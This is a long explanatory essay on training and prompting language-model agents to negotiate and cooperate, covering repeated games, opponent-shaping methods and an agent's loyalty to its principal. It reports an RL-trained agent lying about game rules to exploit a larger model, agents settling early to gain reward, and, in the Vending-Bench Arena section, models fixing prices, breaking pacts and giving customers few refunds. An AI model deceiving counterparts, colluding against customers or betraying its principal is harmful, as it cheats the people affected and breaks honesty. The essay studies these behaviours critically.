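The prompts with MERIT feedback also changed how the agents reasoned. The agents began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what each price would be worth to them, rather than making vague plans to seem uninterested. One agent guessed that the cost was about $350, calculated its score at a price of $450, and concluded that it should make the seller think it might walk away. The buyer uses this kind of knowledge to push the price down, whereas a prosocial agent in Cao and colleagues' game used what it knew about its partner's values to give the partner the right items.

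### Training for a shared solution

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) reward the solution that two agents reach together instead of one agent's gain. They used 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who takes credit for other people's ideas, and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as one agent who wants to cut costs and another who wants the best quality. Two copies of Qwen3-14B argued for up to seven turns, and GPT-4o-mini then judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. Without one, the reward was zero. If they had agreed, one copy summarized the plan and the judge scored it from 0 to 5.

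For each dilemma, the model held eight negotiations. Training compared their scores and made the messages from the higher-scoring ones more probable. It did this only for messages in the discussion, not for the final summary, so that the model would learn to negotiate rather than just write an attractive conclusion.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 to 1.9 rounds. GPT-5.2, acting as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 63 percent of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also trained a version on the same scoring criterion but without negotiation, and its solutions won 42 percent of comparisons with the original model's. Practice at negotiating may explain the difference, but this version also trained on different questions,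 and the study didn't separate the two effects.

Shorter negotiations are weak evidence of better ones. The version that had never practised negotiating also agreed faster than the original model, in 1.67 rounds instead of 2.07, even though the judge rated its solutions worse. Because failing to agree earns no reward, agents may learn to settle before they have dealt with the disagreement, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge.

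As with λ = 1, the reward depends on a single score for the shared outcome, but that score isn't the sum of the two sides' utilities. The judge scores solutions on "Collective Agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and nobody measures how well a solution meets each side's aims. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent's aim is to protect the client's confidence, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed encouraging the client to confess to the authorities, and the judge preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure. If the client refuses, however, the therapist has kept the secret and the prisoner is still in jail, so only the first agent's aim is met.

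## Self-interested training in repeated dilemmas

Deal or No Deal ends after one deal, so a player who takes too much never faces the other again. A retailer and its supplier may negotiate every year, and each can treat the other according to how the last deal went. This gives even a selfish negotiator a reason to share, but agents trained to maximize their own points often fail to learn this.

### How repetition can make sharing pay

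The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, Ana's first, the game looks like this:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana and Ben play once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

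Now suppose they play repeatedly, and Ben uses tit-for-tat: he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ana's previous move. Each round counts 0.9 times as much to Ana as the one before. This 0.9 is the discount factor, which can also stand for a 90 percent chance that the game continues after each round. If Ana always cooperates, her points add up to 30. If she always defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. Alternating between the two moves, starting with defection, gets her 26.3. So Ana should cooperate even if she cares nothing for Ben. If the discount factor were below two-thirds, alternating would get her more points than always cooperating.

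Tit-for-tat is one of many ways to sustain cooperation. The folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could force them down to. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Ben always defects, Ana gets 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she has no reason to cooperate.

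The argument for cooperating also requires the end of the game to be uncertain or distant. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Why ordinary training finds the bad equilibrium

Suppose two agents start by choosing at random. Ana's agent averages 1.5 points in a round when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely to defect. The same happens to Ben's agent. As both defect more often, their average falls from 2.25 points to 1.

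Each agent's update treats the other agent as fixed. It measures the reward for defecting against the other agent as it is now, and ignores that the other agent is learning to defect in response. The agents are also unlikely to discover tit-for-tat by chance, because rewarding cooperation and punishing defection help an agent only if its partner responds, and a partner that moves at random does not.

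In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simple agents that remembered only the previous round. Each agent received −1 when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. Over 50 runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, so they defected almost all the time.

Language models don't start from random moves, and their behavior in repeated games varies widely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people do, while GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single defection. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that the length of the history a model sees can also affect cooperation. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one round of history and 25 percent when it saw 80, whereas Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated. A model that begins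 by cooperating might at least avoid the slide into mutual defection, though neither unconditional cooperation nor permanent retaliation is a good strategy.

### Three repeated games for language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested this with three games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt labels the moves A and B and doesn't name the game.

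The second game, Split No-Comm, is a negotiation without conversation. In each round, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An object is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players can see both sets of values. The players value at least one kind of object differently, but the whole pool is worth the same to each. They simultaneously state how many of each kind of object they want. If the requests for a kind add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise the ten are divided in proportion to the requests, so a player that asks for *p* when the other asks for *q* gets 10*p*/(*p* + *q*).

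Suppose each hat is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben, each book is worth 1 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and each ball is worth 1 to both. An agent that shares by value asks for all the objects it values more than the other agent does, none of the objects the other values more, and half of the rest. A greedy agent asks for all thirty objects.

| | Ben shares by value | Ben is greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana shares by value | 105, 105 | 53.3, 111.7 |
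| Ana is greedy | 111.7, 53.3 | 60, 60 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger request always gets a player at least as much in the current round as a smaller one, whatever the other player does.

Trust-and-Split, the third game, adds private information and messages. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then both request coins under the same rule as before. After the round, each sees the other's hand and request, and so can tell whether the other lied.

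The rules determine what perfect sharers and perfectly greedy players would average per round:

| | Both share | One shares, one is greedy | Both greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 each | 68.3 and 141.7 | 82.5 each |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 each | 25 and 52.5 | 27.5 each |

In Trust-and-Split, the temptation to turn greedy is small compared with the possible punishment. A player that turns greedy gains 2.5 points per round while the other keeps sharing, but loses 22.5 points per round once the other turns greedy too.

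### What individual rewards do to the models

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own points in self-play. All of them ended up greedy in all three games, losing whatever cooperative habits they had. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with more points than two defectors would get, and then its score drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play.

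In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents truthfully told each other their hands and then asked for all ten coins. Telling the truth did not lower an agent's payoff, because its partner would have asked for them all whatever it was told.

Lying becomes useful when the partner acts on what it is told. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI whose parameters they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Averaged over three runs, its reward kept rising while its opponent's fell.

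One of the trained agent's tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, although it knew both hands and it is common knowledge that rock beats scissors. In one example, it reasoned about the arithmetic and never considered that the other player might be deceiving it. Agents trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, began to exploit it after roughly 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

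Both OpenAI models were set to low reasoning effort, and either might have noticed the false rule if it had reasoned for longer. They also couldn't learn between games, while the small model had thousands of games to find their weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show that a small greedy agent would beat them if it had never played them before. But a company can train an agent against a model it expects its suppliers to use, possibly without the suppliers ever finding out.

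### Rewarding the sum

One remedy is to reward each agent with both players' points (λ = 1). In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points each out of a possible 50 when they played copies of themselves. Against greedy agents, however, they averaged 17.5 points and their opponents 50.6.

This resembles what Cao and colleagues found with prosocial agents in one-off games. An agent with λ = 1 has no reason to retaliate against a greedy partner, even though repetition gives it nine more rounds in which to respond. Under the rules, a sharer and a greedy player together average 77.5 points per round, and two greedy players together average 55, so retaliation lowers the total that the agent learned to raise. A principal therefore can't get its agent to punish greed by rewarding the sum, unless the punishment would bring the partner back to sharing.

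The trained cooperators scored even lower than they had to under the rules. A sharer that asks for all ten coins whenever it has the winning hand gets at least 25 points on average, even against a greedy partner. These agents must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten when the coins were worth more to them, perhaps because they had never met a greedy partner in training.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) had already reported the same weakness in small neural networks. In a negotiation game much like Split No-Comm, networks trained on the sum of rewards did well with each other but kept cooperating when a self-interested network took advantage of them.

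### Shaping the other agent's learning

Opponent shaping keeps the self-interested reward but changes how the agent learns from it. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to do better against its partner's current behavior, whereas a LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step and adjusts to do well after that step. It can therefore account for the fact that defecting now will teach its partner to defect.

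Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and usually learned something like tit-for-tat. In a separate test, Foerster and colleagues paired the methods with each other:

| | Ben's agent learns normally | Ben's agent uses LOLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's agent learns normally | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| Ana's agent uses LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

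Each principal does better by choosing LOLA, whatever the other chooses, and both do best when both choose it. The selfish choice therefore also gives the highest total, unlike in the game between hard and soft agents. An agent that tried to exploit a partner it expected to use LOLA got only −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

In its basic form, LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters, and it worked less well when it had to estimate them from behaviour. Its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner that does not try to shape others. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet.

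Duque and colleagues replaced the predicted learning step with a simpler calculation, which they call Advantage Alignment. It assumes that the partner is learning to maximise its own reward, and that the partner chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it does from that round onward than it would normally expect to do. For Ana's agent, the method works as follows:

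1. Work out the advantage of each agent in the current round, *A*¹ for Ana's and *A*² for Ben's.
2. Add up the advantages of Ana's agent in all earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight. Call this sum *S*. It is positive if her agent's dealings with Ben's have gone better than expected.
3. Calculate *A*¹ + βγ*A*²*S*, where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the second term.
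4. If the result is positive, make the action that Ana's agent just took more probable. If it is negative, make the action less probable.

Suppose that giving up some coins costs Ana's agent a little and helps Ben's agent a lot, so *A*¹ = −1 and *A*² = 3, and that βγ = 0.3. If *S* = 2, the result is −1 + 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 0.8, so her agent learns to help. If *S* = −2, it is −1 − 1.8 = −2.8, so her agent learns to withhold help, more strongly than an ordinary learner would. Taking coins that Ben's agent values more has the opposite effects:

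| | *S* = 2 | *S* = 0 | *S* = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the partner (*A*¹ = −1, *A*² = 3) | 0.8 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Take from the partner (*A*¹ = 1, *A*² = −3) | −0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The middle column shows what an ordinary self-interested learner would do at any time. It also applies in the first round, when there are no earlier rounds to add up. An agent can still learn to open generously, because *A*¹ includes later points, and a generous opening earns more of them if the partner reciprocates.

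The calculation acts like a weight λ that changes during the game. With *S* = 2, each point of Ben's advantage counts 0.6 times as much as one of Ana's, and with *S* = −2 it counts −0.6 times as much. In both cases, Ana's agent is still pursuing its own reward rather than acting out of fondness or spite. It treats Ben's agent well after good rounds and badly after bad ones, so that Ben's agent gets more reward if it learns to treat Ana well.

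If things have gone badly for Ana's agent and an action also hurts Ben's, *S* and *A*² are both negative, so their product is positive. Piche and colleagues found that, with a very large β, agents could then raise the second term by doing badly themselves. They used the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play.

Duque and colleagues also proved that Advantage Alignment preserves equilibria. If the agents are already at an equilibrium, the second term contributes nothing. This is desirable when the equilibrium is cooperative, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away from it before they settle there.

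### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues made two changes to apply the method to a language model. They estimated each advantage by comparing a game with others that had the same values or hands, so that a lucky draw would not look like good play. In half of the training games, they paired the agent with an older version of itself instead of the current one.

The table shows average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B, with the first-named agent's points first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy players are simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative player is a model trained on the sum of rewards, and the greedy player is a model trained on its own reward.

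| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Two Advantage Alignment agents reached 86 percent of the highest possible total in Split No-Comm and 83 percent in Trust-and-Split. Greedy opponents gained only a few points more than the agents did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat and averaged 2.96 points out of a possible 3 when playing each other.

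In each of the two negotiation games, two of the eight training runs behind these averages ended in greedy play. If those two scored what greedy agents normally score, the other six averaged about 46 points in Trust-and-Split and 119 in Split No-Comm, more than 90 percent of the maximum in both. The method therefore usually produces very good cooperation but sometimes none, so a principal would have to test an agent before relying on it.

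The last row of the table shows that the agents remain self-interested. They took advantage of partners that always cooperate, since a partner that never retaliates gives them little reason to hold back. In Trust-and-Split, this exploitation reduced the joint total to 82 points, compared with nearly 100 for two cooperative agents.

Piche and colleagues then repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They trained new self-interested agents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split, and the new agents learned to cooperate because that earned them the most. This is a harder test than playing a fixed greedy opponent, since the new agents could search for weaknesses, but it doesn't guarantee that none exist.

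Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was enough in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where the model first has to work out what counts as cooperating. Playing against older versions was also not enough by itself, since the agents became greedy in all three games when Piche and colleagues kept the older partners but removed the second term from the calculation (β = 0).

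Training with this method requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. These are easy to get in self-play, where one developer controls both sides, but a company couldn't expect a real supplier to reveal how much it valued each deal. Once trained, the agent no longer needs this information. Piche and colleagues succeeded only with Qwen-2.5. When they used the same settings to train Olmo 3, another open model, in Trust-and-Split, the model ended up producing malformed text in all three attempts.

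Their experiments had only two players, but the method extends to more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the general formula, which adds a term for every other agent. Duque and colleagues tested small networks in a game where seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if others remain nearby. Five copies of their best network played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a network trained to exploit others scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94.

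The rules also make reciprocity easier than it is in most negotiations. After every round, each player learns exactly what the other wanted and asked for, so an agent can tell greed from need, which Ben can't do in Deal or No Deal. The division rule gives the players something in every round, so retaliation leaves each with half the coins and never causes a failed deal.

### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

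Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without any special calculation. They trained small networks in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using ordinary reinforcement learning in one version and a new method in another. Each agent played half its games against another learner and the rest against simple players with random habits, such as cooperating 80 percent of the time after being cheated. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

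With both learning methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple players, or told the agents who their partner was, the learners defected. They explain this in three steps:

1. Facing many unknown partners, an agent learns to work out what its partner is like and adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. Its partner can behave so that cooperating is the agent's best reply, while keeping most of the gain.
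3. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

They checked each step by training separate agents for it. An agent that knows its partner's type from the start has less need to adapt, so its partner has less to influence.

This seems to conflict with Piche and colleagues' finding that training with older copies of the same model did not by itself prevent greed. But those copies are probably much more alike than players with random habits, and so give an agent less reason to adapt. Nobody has yet shown that varied partners are enough for language models in a negotiation, where agents can behave in far more ways than in a game with two moves.

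### Agents told to think ahead

Training on individual rewards made models greedy, but instructing them to maximise the same reward over many rounds can have a different effect. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave Gemini Pro such instructions, without further training, in two games that are neither fully cooperative nor zero-sum.

In the first game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the capacity and gain 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but gain 0.9. A selfish agent would then have an incentive to raise its bid to about 0.35, which would gain it 1.2 if the other still bid 0.1.

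The result depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their gain in the current round moved to the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. The agents approached the highest joint total with a third prompt, which kept each agent's own total as the objective but also explained that lower bids would help everyone. It suggested signalling with a low bid, matching a partner that bids low and punishing one that doesn't. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when given the chance, but this prompt already contained most of the strategy.

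The second game is a standard model of competing producers. If two firms produce *x* and *y*, the first earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). In equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75 instead, each earns about 28. In one run, the agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other followed. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75.

Yao and colleagues estimated how much weight the first agent seemed to place on the other's earnings. An agent that maximises its own earnings plus λ times the other's would choose *x* so that λ = (15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*. By this measure, the first agent's weight rose from 0 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.875 and finally 1, which they interpret as growing trust. But the agent produced 3.75 in each of the last three of those rounds, so the estimate rose from 0.5 to 1 only because the other agent cut its output.

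The agents' later behaviour looks more like reciprocity than a stable concern for the other side. When Yao and colleagues made the other agent raise its output to 5.625, the first agent raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the other lowered its output. In another run, an agent raised its output slightly in the ninth of ten rounds, and in the last it chose its most profitable output. This behaviour was neither fully cooperative nor perfectly rational. A fully cooperative agent would have kept its output low to the end, and two perfectly rational players who knew that the game had ten rounds would never have cooperated.

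In games with more than two agents, the agents cooperated when they could observe each agent's choice, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own earnings from the total alone, but can't tell whom to reward or punish. Agents also stopped cooperating and acted in their own interest when one could gain much more than the other from the game.

In both games, the joint total counts only the agents' payoffs. When two bidders each cut their bid from 0.5 to 0.1, the network operator collects 0.2 instead of 1. The same kind of reciprocity can let sellers keep prices high.

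## Whether an agent should pursue the joint gain

A high joint total is one standard for judging a negotiation, but an agent should not necessarily aim for it. An agent usually works for only one party, and a deal can affect people who had no say in it.

### The argument for full cooperation

The argument that agents should maximise joint welfare (λ = 1) has three premises:

1. Other things being equal, a larger total gain is better than a smaller one.
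2. Most people will be on both sides of many deals.
3. Over many deals, good and bad shares roughly even out, so people who are on both sides gain most when the totals are largest.

If all three are true, nearly everyone gains when all agents cooperate.

Suppose that self-interested agents negotiating over Ana and Ben's pool usually end up at (9, 4), because whoever is in Ana's position can bluff. Cooperative agents reach (6, 10). A person who is in each position half the time averages 6.5 points per deal with self-interested agents and 8 with cooperative ones. Harsanyi asked what an observer would choose if she had an even chance of being either party. This person will actually be in both positions, so she can favour the larger total out of self-interest.

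The weakest premise is that people are on both sides. People buy and sell second-hand goods, but few tenants ever let a flat, few workers ever hire anyone, and Walmart is always the buyer when it deals with its suppliers. Suppose somebody is in Ana's position, the stronger one, in a fraction *q* of her deals. She averages 10 − 4*q* points with cooperative agents and 4 + 5*q* with self-interested ones, so cooperation is better for her only if *q* is below two-thirds. If *q* is three-quarters, cooperation lowers her average from 7.75 to 7. The shares may also never even out because deals differ in size, and one bad house sale can cost a person more than she gains from a lifetime of small purchases.

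Even if the premises are true, they support a rule for everybody, which a single principal doesn't choose. Mohan chooses only his own agent, and he may do better with a selfish one whatever Aruna's agent does. The argument is more useful to somebody who sets the behaviour of many agents. A marketplace could admit only cooperative agents. A developer whose model represents both buyers and sellers could give all their agents the same objective, as Anthropic could have done in Project Deal, where Claude represented everyone.

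### Loyalty to the principal

People who send an agent into a negotiation expect it to take their side, but an agent with λ = 1 doesn't. Against a self-interested agent, it concedes whenever the other side gains more than its own principal loses.

In the house sale, the total gain is £20,000 at any price, so if Aruna's agent has λ = 1, it has no reason to prefer £69,000 to £51,000, or even to refuse £45,000, which is below the least she would accept. At £45,000, she would lose £5,000 and Mohan would gain £25,000, which still totals £20,000. A self-interested agent can learn to exploit this indifference, as Piche and colleagues' greedy agents did with cooperative ones.

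An agent with λ = 1 can also fail by its own standard. It can't see what the other party gains, so it has to rely on what the other agent tells it. If Ana's agent falsely claims that each ball is worth 3 points to her, Ben's cooperative agent will hand over all three, and the total will fall from 16 to 13. An agent that defended Ben's interests would have kept the total higher.

A defender of joint welfare can reply that Ben has no complaint if he agreed to the arrangement. He might well agree if it also binds the people he deals with, because he would expect to gain from their cooperation in other deals. But such agreement justifies full cooperation only for principals who know about it and have some assurance that the other side is bound too. A company that advertised an agent as the customer's own negotiator and quietly gave it λ = 1 would deceive its customers.

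Disloyal agents also give their principals a reason to mislead them. Suppose Aruna and Mohan each tell an agent their limit, and the two agents honestly exchange these numbers and split the difference. Telling the agent a limit is then the same as submitting a sealed offer, so both principals misstate their limits and end up with 84 percent of the possible gain, as they did when they bid for themselves. To do better, the agents would have to learn their principals' true limits another way, such as from past purchases.

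### What lawyers and brokers owe

Under the common law of agency, someone who negotiates for another person, the principal, owes them a duty of loyalty. The agent must act for the principal's benefit in the matters handled for them, and may not also act for the other side unless the principal consents. An agent that secretly gave the other side's gains the same weight as its principal's would probably breach this duty.

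Loyalty doesn't permit everything, though. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most American states base their own rules, forbid a lawyer to knowingly tell the other side something false about a material fact. But according to the official comment on that rule, a statement about the price a party would accept is, by convention, usually not a statement of material fact. A lawyer can therefore usually say that her client won't sell for less than £65,000 when he would take £50,000. Misstatements like this prevent worthwhile sales, so agents that followed lawyers' rules exactly would still lose some of the surplus.

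In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* described how technology companies are having to consider the rules of negotiation for machines that act for people. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company is asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while still respecting fair outcomes. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other party.

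The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how it should judge other agents' reliability without becoming too suspicious. Another idea is a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this to a power of attorney and adds that Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. The company is still exploring these questions and has not adopted a policy. They also don't imply λ = 1, since a lawyer who avoids crushing the other side still works for her client.

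Realtid also describes an experiment from September 2026 in which 201 Anthropic employees at six offices swapped books through AI agents. Each person gave an agent a ranked list of books. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did slightly better for their principals, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, with the more powerful Opus improved results six times as much.

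The cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everybody would get one, according to NDTV Profit. Their principals therefore gave up a little for other people's benefit. But the gap of 0.02 between the two groups doesn't show whether cooperation raised the total, which depends on how much the people who received the better books gained. It also doesn't show how the ruthless agents would have fared if all the agents had been ruthless.

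In their report on the experiment, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents to human intermediaries. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such a test would be useful however much weight an agent gives to the other side's interests, because an agent that misunderstands what its client wants can't calculate the joint total either.

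### Between partisanship and full cooperation

One compromise between fighting by any means and treating both parties equally is honest partisanship, in which the agent pursues only its principal's interests but doesn't lie. Ana's agent could ask for the balls and decline to say what they are worth to her, but it couldn't exaggerate their value. If it followed a stricter rule than lawyers do, it also couldn't lie about the worst deal she would accept.

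Honest partisans could get much of the value that current agents miss. In Liu and colleagues' AgenticPay, for example, the agents that agreed to poor contracts served their own principals badly as well as failing to cooperate, since each could have got more for its principal without leaving the other worse off. In games without money, an honest partisan could also have a very small positive λ, so that it gives up anything its principal doesn't want. Ben's agent would then let Ana have the hats, which are worth nothing to Ben.

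Honest partisans can still hide their principals' limits and hold out for too much. Conditional cooperation addresses this by having an agent cooperate only with agents that do the same. Suppose Aruna's and Mohan's agents know their principals' true limits, and each can check the other's policy before making an offer. If both are conditional cooperators, they exchange the limits honestly and each principal gains 0.083 on average. Otherwise both shade their offers and each principal gains 0.070. A self-interested agent can no longer get the 0.111 it would get against an unconditionally honest agent, so neither principal benefits from choosing a self-interested one.

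An agent pursuing the joint gain can't easily check whether the other side is acting in good faith. A signed document like the one Anthropic is considering could show what rules an agent is supposed to follow, but not whether the model follows them or whether Mohan told his agent the truth. Agents can also judge each other by past behaviour, as those trained with Advantage Alignment did, but this works best when they meet repeatedly and can find out afterwards what the other side wanted.

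A principal can also ask for the largest joint gain that leaves it with at least some minimum. For Ana, different minimums lead to these deals if Ben's agent simply maximises the total:

| Ana's minimum | Deal (Ana, Ben) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or less | (6, 10) | 16 |
| 7 | (7, 8) | 15 |
| 8 | (8, 6) | 14 |
| 9 | (9, 4) | 13 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 10 |

A low minimum protects the principal from the worst deals and reduces the joint gain little or not at all. But if Ana insists on 7 and Ben on 9, no division satisfies both, and they get nothing. Against a self-interested agent, the principal may also get only the minimum. If Aruna's agent maximises the total subject to a price of at least £60,000, it is indifferent among all higher prices, and an opponent that works this out will offer exactly £60,000. Aruna therefore has to choose the minimum as carefully as a final demand, because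 she gives money away if it is too low and may lose the sale if it is too high.

### When the negotiators gain and others lose

All of these compromises concern the two parties to a deal. Their joint gain can still come at other people's expense, as when competing sellers agree to keep prices high.

Suppose two shops sell bottled water that costs them $1 a bottle. Four customers would pay up to $2 for a bottle and eight would pay up to $1.25. All twelve buy if the shops compete until the price falls to $1, but only the first four buy if the shops agree to charge $2.

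| | Price of $1 | Price of $2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottles sold | 12 | 4 |
| Sellers' joint gain | $0 | $4 |
| Buyers' joint gain | $6 | $0 |
| Everyone's gain | $6 | $4 |

The buyers lose $6. The sellers together gain $4 of that, and nobody gets the other $2, because eight people go without water that they valued at more than it cost to supply. If each shop's agent maximises the shops' joint gain, both will choose the higher price.

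Full cooperation would also make the pact more stable. At $2, each shop sells two bottles and gains $2. If one secretly cuts its price to $1.99, it sells all four and gains $3.96, while the other gains nothing. A self-interested agent would take the extra $1.96, and so would any agent that puts a weight below 0.98 on the other shop's gain. At λ = 1, however, undercutting lowers the agent's objective from 4 to 3.96, so the agent keeps the pact. Because the pact holds the price at $2, buyers are better off when the sellers' agents can't trust each other to keep it.

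A defender of joint welfare can reply that this case doesn't refute the original argument, whose first premise was that a larger total is better. The pact lowers the combined total for everyone, including the buyers, from $6 to $4. The mistake was to count only the negotiators' gains. If the agents put a weight of μ on the buyers' gains, the pact changes the agents' objective by 4 − 6μ, and they reject it when μ is above two-thirds.

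That reply preserves the principle but makes it much harder to apply. The agents would need to estimate how much the price matters to customers who aren't in the negotiation, and the sellers who profit from the pact may be the ones checking those estimates. A simpler approach is to forbid certain deals outright. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal under the Sherman Act without asking whether a particular agreement did more good than harm. An agent could follow a similar rule without calculating anybody's utility.

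### Price pacts in Vending-Bench Arena

Language models have already formed pacts like this in a simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a benchmark called *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores a model on its bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending-machine business. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete in it.

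According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's mission was to make more money than the others. The models could send complaints to a management address, but they got an automatic reply and management never intervened. Inc. Russia adds that the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because they all used human names.

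GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first pact, that nobody should sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched the new price. Sol reported Opus 5 to management and demanded a penalty, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price pacts in all six games. It also tried to divide the market by type of product, and it offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it. Sometimes it planned to break a pact while still negotiating it. In all, it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It may have made more agreements than they did, so it wasn't necessarily less reliable per agreement. At one point it recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act,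 but TechRepublic reports that it later returned to similar schemes.

Breaking a price-fixing pact can help customers, so Opus 5's unreliability could partly benefit them. In the water incident, though, customers saved only one cent per bottle, and the sellers still earned 64 cents over cost. More rounds of undercutting would have helped customers more, and refusing to fix prices at all would probably have helped them most.

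The models' mission explains some of this behaviour. A pact that makes all three sellers equally richer doesn't help any of them to win, so a seller benefits only if the others keep the pact and it doesn't. An agent with λ = 1 might have kept its promises and left customers paying $2.15. Opus 5 also hurt customers in other ways that weren't necessary for success. It paid them only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

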